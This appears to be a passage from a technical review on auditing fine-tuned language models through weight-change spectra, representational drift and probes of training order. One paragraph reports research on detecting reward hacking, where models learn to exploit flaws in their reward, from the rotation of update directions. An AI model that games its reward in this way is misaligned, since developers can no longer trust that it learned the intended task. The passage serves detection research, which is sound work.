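How much an auditor can learn from a few directions depends on how much of the new behaviour they contain. Cai and colleagues replaced each ΔW with its first term alone, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, scaled up to the size of the whole change. After reinforcement learning, these models kept on average about 99% of the fully trained models' performance on reasoning tests. The same replacement didn't work for SFT or distillation, which needed many more directions.

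*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the weights follow a similarly simple path through training. A rank-1 approximation of that path kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, and progress along the main direction was roughly linear in the number of steps.

The enlargement is an important qualification, because without it the first direction would be too small to have much effect. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that this direction stands out but holds little of the energy of ΔW, almost all of which is in a long tail of weaker directions. So the direction that matters most for reasoning may still account for little of the total weight change.

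Ye and colleagues also found that models with only the first direction usually did worse outside mathematics. One 32B model's score for following instructions fell from 53.4 to 46.7, and its safety score fell from 86.6 to 82.2. They conclude that the tail maintains these other abilities. But enlarging the first direction might itself have lowered the scores. Removing the tail without enlarging anything would help distinguish between the two explanations.

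This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, because the strongest direction of ΔW may lie far from the principal directions of W. It may also help explain the stripes they report. A rank-1 change has the form σuvᵀ, so if a few entries of u are large, the change is largest in the corresponding rows. Rounding would hide much of the change in the other rows and leave these visible.

### How much of the spectrum is specific to the behaviour

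A strong first direction in a weight change doesn't show that the model has learned anything in particular. Altaf compared the spectra of weight changes with those of random matrices. After SFT on a small Qwen model, the first direction of ΔW held 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for random matrices. But training on Wikipedia gave 4.0%, and training on text with scrambled word order gave 9.0%, the highest of all.

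DPO gave almost the same spectrum when Altaf swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer in 65% of new pairs, while the control trained on the half-swapped pairs did so in 51%, which is about chance. The strongest directions also depended only partly on the data. Their similarity score is 1 for identical sets of directions and 0.02–0.04 for random ones. Two SFT-like runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26–0.32, and runs on different data still scored 0.20–0.22. An auditor should therefore compare a suspicious direction with those from an ordinary fine-tune of the same model.

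Rounding can also create directions in ΔW. In OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the entries of ΔW for the reinforcement learning stage are exactly zero, and only 3% of its directions are stronger than rounding alone could produce, compared with 13% for the DPO stage. The strongest few directions may be real, but most of the weaker ones could be artifacts of rounding the weights for storage.

### How the update turns during training

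Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the spectrum of ΔW during training. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models with LoRA, limiting each ΔW to 16 directions. Reinforcement learning concentrated the energy in fewer directions at every learning rate they tried. SFT spread it across more directions at moderate learning rates, where SFT also worked best.

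To find the cause, the researchers changed SFT into reinforcement learning one step at a time. The decisive step was subtracting the average reward for each prompt. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers to a question. Before the subtraction, the answers have weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training only reinforces the right ones. Subtracting the average of ½ changes the weights to ½, ½, −½ and −½, so training also pushes the model away from the wrong ones. In the researchers' theory, the subtraction largely cancels what the four answers have in common and leaves the contrasts between them.

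This points to a different mechanism from the one Zhu and colleagues propose, which begins with a model learning from its own fresh answers. Liu and colleagues saw the same concentration when they trained on a fixed set of answers with the average subtracted, but not when they trained on the same answers without the subtraction. However, they measured the spectrum of ΔW, not its position relative to W, so both mechanisms could be at work.

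They also found that, at small learning rates, the directions of ΔW rotated much faster in reinforcement learning than in SFT, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotated the directions of W less. These findings can both be true because a small update can change direction quickly without rotating the much larger matrix it is added to.

Zhu and colleagues found that separate runs change many of the same weights, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different reinforcement learning models don't share update directions the way SFT models do. Both findings can be true because a map of changed weights doesn't show which way they moved. If one run changes two weights by 1 and 1, and another changes them by 1 and −1, the maps are identical but the updates are orthogonal. An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction found in one reinforcement learning run will help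 detect the same behaviour in another.

Rotation might itself be a warning sign of reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the dominant direction of ΔW at steps 20 and 80 of training and found that it had rotated further in runs where the model learned to exploit flaws in its reward than in clean runs. This test requires checkpoints from during training, which outside auditors usually don't have. It also requires a clean run for comparison, because ordinary reinforcement learning rotates its updates too.

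## Fine-tuning in sequence: drift and traces of order

Further training keeps moving a network's activations, even on inputs the network already handles well, and two runs of the same training move them to different places. An auditor comparing a model before and after fine-tuning needs to know how much of this drift to expect, to avoid treating every difference as something the fine-tuning taught. It would also help to know whether the order of training leaves traces that the auditor can detect afterwards.

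### Stable behaviour, changing codes

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right depending on the colour of the walls at the start. Once the mice did this reliably, the researchers recorded the same neurons for a month. On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about the type of trial, but only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Silencing the recorded region cut the mice's accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, which shows that the region was involved in the task.

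*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task that doesn't revert to its mean and leaves performance on the task unchanged. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some of the drift measured in animals to changes in how they take in a scene. Researchers can avoid that complication with language models by giving two checkpoints exactly the same tokens.

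Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the mouse recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*. A linear decoder fitted on one day did worse on other days, and its error grew with the time between them. A single decoder fitted to several days at once did only slightly worse than decoders fitted separately to each day. The drift lined up more with directions in which the neurons already fluctuated within a session than with directions that encoded behaviour, although it overlapped with the behavioural directions more than expected by chance. By analogy, a direction that an auditor extracts from one checkpoint may work poorly on a later one, and a direction fitted to several checkpoints may work better.

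### How noise rotates a representation

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, gives a theory of drift in artificial networks. The simplest case is a one-layer network, y = Wx, that learns to keep the m input directions with the most variance and discard the other n − m. Many weight matrices do this equally well, because rotating the output loses nothing. Once the network has reached one of these solutions, each new input changes the weights by

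ΔW = ηW x∥x⊥ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate, x∥ is the part of the input that the network keeps and x⊥ is the part it discards. An input that lies wholly in either part changes nothing. An input with both parts pushes the weights slightly off the solution, and over time these pushes add up to a random rotation of the output. The network thus drifts because of inputs it has learned to ignore.

If the kept directions all have variance 1 and the discarded ones all have variance λ, Pashakhanloo's formula for the rate of rotation between two kept directions reduces to

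D = η³(n − m)λ² / [8(1 − λ)].

Doubling the number of discarded directions doubles the drift rate, and raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies it by 5.3. The same dependence on ignored inputs appears in a linear autoencoder and a supervised two-layer network, both trained by stochastic gradient descent. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, found that an input's representation drifts more slowly the more often the input appears in training.

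A rotation preserves lengths, so this kind of drift doesn't change the share of variance a feature explains and can't push the feature into a low-variance direction. It does make any previously recorded direction outdated, including the latents of a dictionary trained on the base model, perhaps soonest for rare features. But the theory describes networks long after they have converged, and the factor η³ makes the rotation slow at small learning rates. In a short fine-tuning run, most of the movement probably comes from the new data.

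### Knowledge that a probe can still find

In continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, training on new data clearly changes the representation. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, point out that shuffling a network's last hidden units would ruin its accuracy without destroying any information, because the output layer would be reading the wrong units. To distinguish this kind of mismatch from lost information, they froze the network after it had learned a new task and trained a fresh linear probe on the old one.

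| First task | Network's accuracy, before and after later tasks | Fresh probe, after later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-10, then the other half | 85% → 64% | 80% |
| A tenth of CIFAR-100, then nine more | 82% → 21% | 65% |

In the CIFAR-10 network, a probe trained before the second task had scored 86%, so probe accuracy fell by less than six points. Yet a standard similarity score between the two versions of the last block had fallen to 0.22, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost something, equally as weak as a high score was as evidence that two of the small networks taught easy and hard features computed the same things.

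*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, which a linear probe can undo, from deep forgetting, in which the classes lose their separation. However, probes can make forgetting look shallower than it is, because they also draw on whatever the network learned later. With one of the loss functions that Davari and colleagues tried, probe accuracy on the first task rose as the network trained on other tasks.

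Those networks had stopped performing the old task, so by the definition above they were forgetting, not drifting. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, preserved the old behaviour with replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training. A recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks this way stayed at 95% accuracy or better on nearly all of them, but the correlation between its old and new activity on the first task fell to 0.59 over the full sequence. The timing of individual units' activity changed more (correlation 0.43) than their average activity (0.63). In image classifiers, later layers drifted faster than early ones.

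Si and Qin also tried to stop the drift. A strong penalty on changing important weights nearly froze the image classifier's representations, but the classifier then learned later tasks poorly. They also combined replay with a penalty on changes to the first task's activations. Strengthening this penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task steady, but the network did worse on new tasks. They do not conclude that drift itself is useful, since the penalty may restrict learning in other ways.

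The results on a method called Learning without Forgetting seem the closest to RLHF, because the method constrains a network's outputs but not its activations, much as RLHF's divergence penalty does. It produced an intermediate amount of drift. So a language model's activations on a subject may well have changed even if its answers haven't.

### When latents seem to disappear

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) studied how such movement affects a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They trained an SAE on an image classifier's activations after one task, then kept the SAE fixed while training the classifier on further tasks. Many latents stopped activating on the old images. They then fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones and passed the mapped activations through the same SAE. Many of the missing latents became active again, and in one setting with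 Learning without Forgetting, almost all did.

They also report that no latent was lost, but their criterion almost guarantees this result. A latent counts as lost only if the linear map fails to restore it and a classifier trained to predict its firing correctly predicts none of the cases where it fires. Random guessing would usually get some of these right. The recovery by the linear map is more persuasive evidence.

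An auditor who applies a base model's SAE to a much later checkpoint could therefore mistake moved features for deleted ones. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that an SAE trained on a base model usually still works on the chat version, so chat-tuning seems to cause less trouble here than a new image task does. Fitting a linear map first might help, but it could also erase evidence of narrow fine-tuning, because the map's constant term would remove the kind of constant shift that such tuning leaves behind.

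### How far apart two runs land

None of this measures how much difference an auditor should expect from retraining alone. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B several times, each time for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calling. They changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of the small LoRA matrices.

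Their distance measure uses SAEs trained on the base model at layers 14 and 22. They ran 500 passages of general text through a model and took the activations at each passage's last token. For every pair of latents, one from each layer, they multiplied the two values and averaged the product over the passages. The 10,000 pairs with the largest averages form the model's co-activation graph, and each pair is an edge. The distance between two models is

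D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph).

Models fine-tuned with different seeds were 0.034–0.038 apart and 0.057–0.062 from the base model. Fine-tuning replaced roughly 290–320 of the 10,000 edges, while two reruns differed from each other in about 175–195. The distance between two runs of the same fine-tuning was thus more than half the distance that an auditor would attribute to fine-tuning.

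Chen and colleagues therefore require a reported change to pass two checks. In the matched-base control, they compute the same statistic on the base model, with the same SAE and text, and attribute only the difference to training. In the graph of a model trained with reinforcement learning, a few latents receive a large share of the total weight, but this fails the check as a sign of the training because the top 1% of layer-22 latents already receive 42.7% of the weight in the base model. A supposed scaling law in the same statistic also disappeared once the researchers corrected for dictionary size.

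A run passes the seed-noise test if it is farther from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
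| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Only SFT has an effect that clearly exceeds its own noise. DPO's effect is borderline, and the effect of the short reinforcement learning runs can't be distinguished from their noise. At 29 steps, every SFT run was also farther from the base model than every DPO run, but the learning rate for DPO was ten times lower, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

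The DPO results also show that such counts are fragile. In an earlier version of the analysis, 0 runs passed at 12 steps, 2 at 29 and 4 at 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. The researchers then found that building the same graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as using a new seed. When they built every graph on one type of GPU, the trend disappeared, and they withdrew the claim.

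A small number of reruns also limits certainty. If the base model were just another run, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so all k runs would pass with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1), however large the distances are. For four runs, that limit is 20%. A later set of 20 SFT runs all passed, which lowers the limit to below 5%.

### What the seed-noise test can't see

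Accuracy at function calling rose in the reinforcement learning runs, so the models did learn something. This doesn't show that the change is hidden inside them, because the graphs came from general text, where a function-calling skill may not be active, and a version of the test that used function-calling prompts failed to detect even SFT.

The test can also miss a change that every run shares. Suppose each run moves the activations by a common shift of length m and a run-specific shift of length r, all at right angles to one another. A run then ends up √(m² + r²) from the base and √2 r from any other run. It is farther from the base than from the other runs only if m is greater than r, so the test misses even a perfectly consistent change if that change is smaller than the run-specific noise. Averaging four runs would halve the run-specific part and leave m intact. Chen and colleagues use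 a measure that isn't an ordinary distance, but they also warn that a result within the noise can't rule out a shared change.

The graph is biased toward common, strong features. A pair of latents that both reach 4 on half of the inputs has an average product of 8, while a pair that both reach 1 on 1% of inputs has an average of 0.01. A late behaviour this rare and weak would hardly ever make the top 10,000. Consistent with this, most of the edges that only SFT removed led to a single latent for numbers, whitespace and markup. The SFT signature is real but mainly a change in how the model handles boilerplate, and the causal tests didn't establish that SFT had changed the underlying mechanism.

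### The principal components of drift

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, on each of four tasks. Chopra then subtracted the original activations from the new ones at each token, removed the mean, and applied PCA to the result. The table gives the leading component's share of the remaining variance.

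| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| School mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Calling tools | 74.8% | 17.7% |

Most of the variation in the drift lies along one direction early in the network and spreads out later, so an auditor could read off most of the early drift from a single component. It is doubtful whether that component has anything to do with the new behaviour. At layer 22, in all four tasks, the largest group of latents aligned with the leading components was those a language model had judged unrelated to the training, such as latents for particular people or places. This somewhat supports the claim that comparisons favour high variance over relevance, although the judge was told to label a latent unrelated whenever it saw no connection.

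Massive activations might also explain the concentration at layer 7. Chopra pooled tokens from all positions, so a few tokens with extreme values could account for most of the variance in the difference. Leaving those tokens out would be an easy way to check this.

Chopra's other main result is that the cosine similarity between original and fine-tuned activations never fell below 0.96, while the cosine similarity between their SAE latents fell as low as 0.557. This gap is less surprising given how the two scores behave. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by a vector of length 0.28, and any large component that all activations share keeps the cosine high. SAE latents have thresholds, so a modest shift in activations can switch many of them on or off. Without reruns, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall in either score is specific to the task.

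The paper claims that safety training is unusual in that it changes early layers most, but the count behind this claim has little to do with the model. Chopra listed the ten latents that flipped most often for each component flagged as unusual, then compared the totals. Safety training has 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 because three components were flagged at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

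### A direction for recency

The studies so far show that training moves activations, but not whether activations record when the model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this in *Fresh in Memory*. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a made-up alias so that the names would carry no clues from pretraining, and divided the aliases into six sets. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the sets one after another, for five epochs each.

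Afterwards they asked the model about the aliases in a form it hadn't seen in training, such as "What does … mean?", and averaged the activations for each set. When they projected the six averages onto the direction from the last set's average to the first's, the averages lined up in the order of training. The direction was roughly the same in four independent runs with different aliases and prompts. The researchers suspect it was already present in the pretrained model, which would make it another direction that fine-tuning reuses.

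Averages can line up even if individual activations are too mixed to separate, so the researchers also trained linear probes to tell the sets apart. The probes distinguished the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy on aliases they hadn't seen. Adjacent sets were harder to distinguish, especially early ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and, with about 85% accuracy, in Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA. Probes performed at chance when the model had trained on all six sets mixed together from the start.

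What the direction encodes is less clear than the word "recency" suggests:

- When the researchers trained on one of the earlier sets again, its average moved to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't record first exposure.
- Training on a set for 15 epochs instead of five pushed its average further towards that end, so the amount of training matters as well.
- Aliases that the model had never seen fell at the opposite end, and a direction that separates seen from unseen aliases also put the six sets in order.

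To test whether the direction reflects how confident the model is or how large its activations are, the researchers matched the sets on six statistics of the activations and, separately, on seven statistics of the output scores. Neither kind of matching made much difference at most token positions.

The trace was also hard to remove. The researchers trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, so that nothing in the training favored keeping them distinct. Probe accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs, but stayed above the 50% expected by chance. In the balanced linear networks, by contrast, further training on all the data left no record of order. The trace seems to be tied more to the aliases than to individual training examples. When every alias appeared in both of two stages but with different questions, probes could identify a question's stage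 only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this weaker trace.

### Why PCA misses it

The plane that best separates the six averages accounts for only 1.13% of the variance in the activations. In a two-stage version of the experiment, the early and late aliases overlapped completely in a plot of the activations' top two principal components.

Llama 3.2 1B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so two directions chosen at random would account for about 0.1% of the variance. The 1.13% figure is more than ten times that, but well below the nearly 7% that the top principal component accounted for.

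A probe succeeds because it ranks directions by how well they separate groups, while PCA ranks them by total variance. Suppose two equally common groups have averages a distance δ apart along some direction, and each is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best cut-off classifies a fraction Φ(δ/(2s)) correctly, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Accuracy reaches 90% when δ is about 2.6 times s, whether s is 10 or 0.01. The total variance is s² + δ²/4, so PCA can rank a direction with small s near the bottom even when it separates the groups well.

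Training the probe required labels, though, so an auditor who didn't know which aliases came late in training couldn't have trained it. PCA is the only unsupervised method the paper tests, so an SAE might still find the recency direction.

### The missing measurement

The recency direction, which marks when the model learned something, has low variance. The claim about learning order concerns the content the model learned, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't measure how much variance each dataset's content explains.

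One hint in their figures points the other way. If we scale every activation to length 1, the total variance within a group is one minus the average cosine similarity between its members. In the two-stage experiment, this variance at the last token is about 0.48 for the early aliases and 0.59 for the late ones, so it is about 20% higher for what the model learned later. But this includes variance from every source, and the difference may only mean that the model had partly forgotten the early aliases and treated them more alike.

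One could start with the existing models, regressing the activations for each set's aliases on a known fact, such as the person's occupation, and comparing the variance explained between sets. The test would include only aliases about which the model still answers correctly. The weakness is that all six sets teach the same kinds of fact, so the later ones can reuse directions that the earlier ones established.

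A better experiment would teach the same aliases a different yes-or-no fact at each stage. Each fact should be independent of the others and true of half the aliases, so that the factor p(1−p) is equal for all six. The order should vary across six groups of runs so that each fact is taught at a different stage in each group, with several seeds per order. A control group should learn all six facts together. Replaying earlier facts would keep the model from forgetting them, and training would continue until the model answered all six equally well. The researchers would then show the model each alias in a new, neutral prompt and measure the variance that each fact explains, as Lampinen and colleagues did in small networks.

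If the same fact explained less variance when the model learned it later, and the drop was larger than the difference between seeds, that would be direct evidence for the claim about learning order in a language model. Every alias appears at every stage, so how recently the model saw an alias couldn't produce the result. Training SAEs on the final activations, and on their difference from the base model's, would then show whether the facts that explain the least variance are also the ones without a latent.
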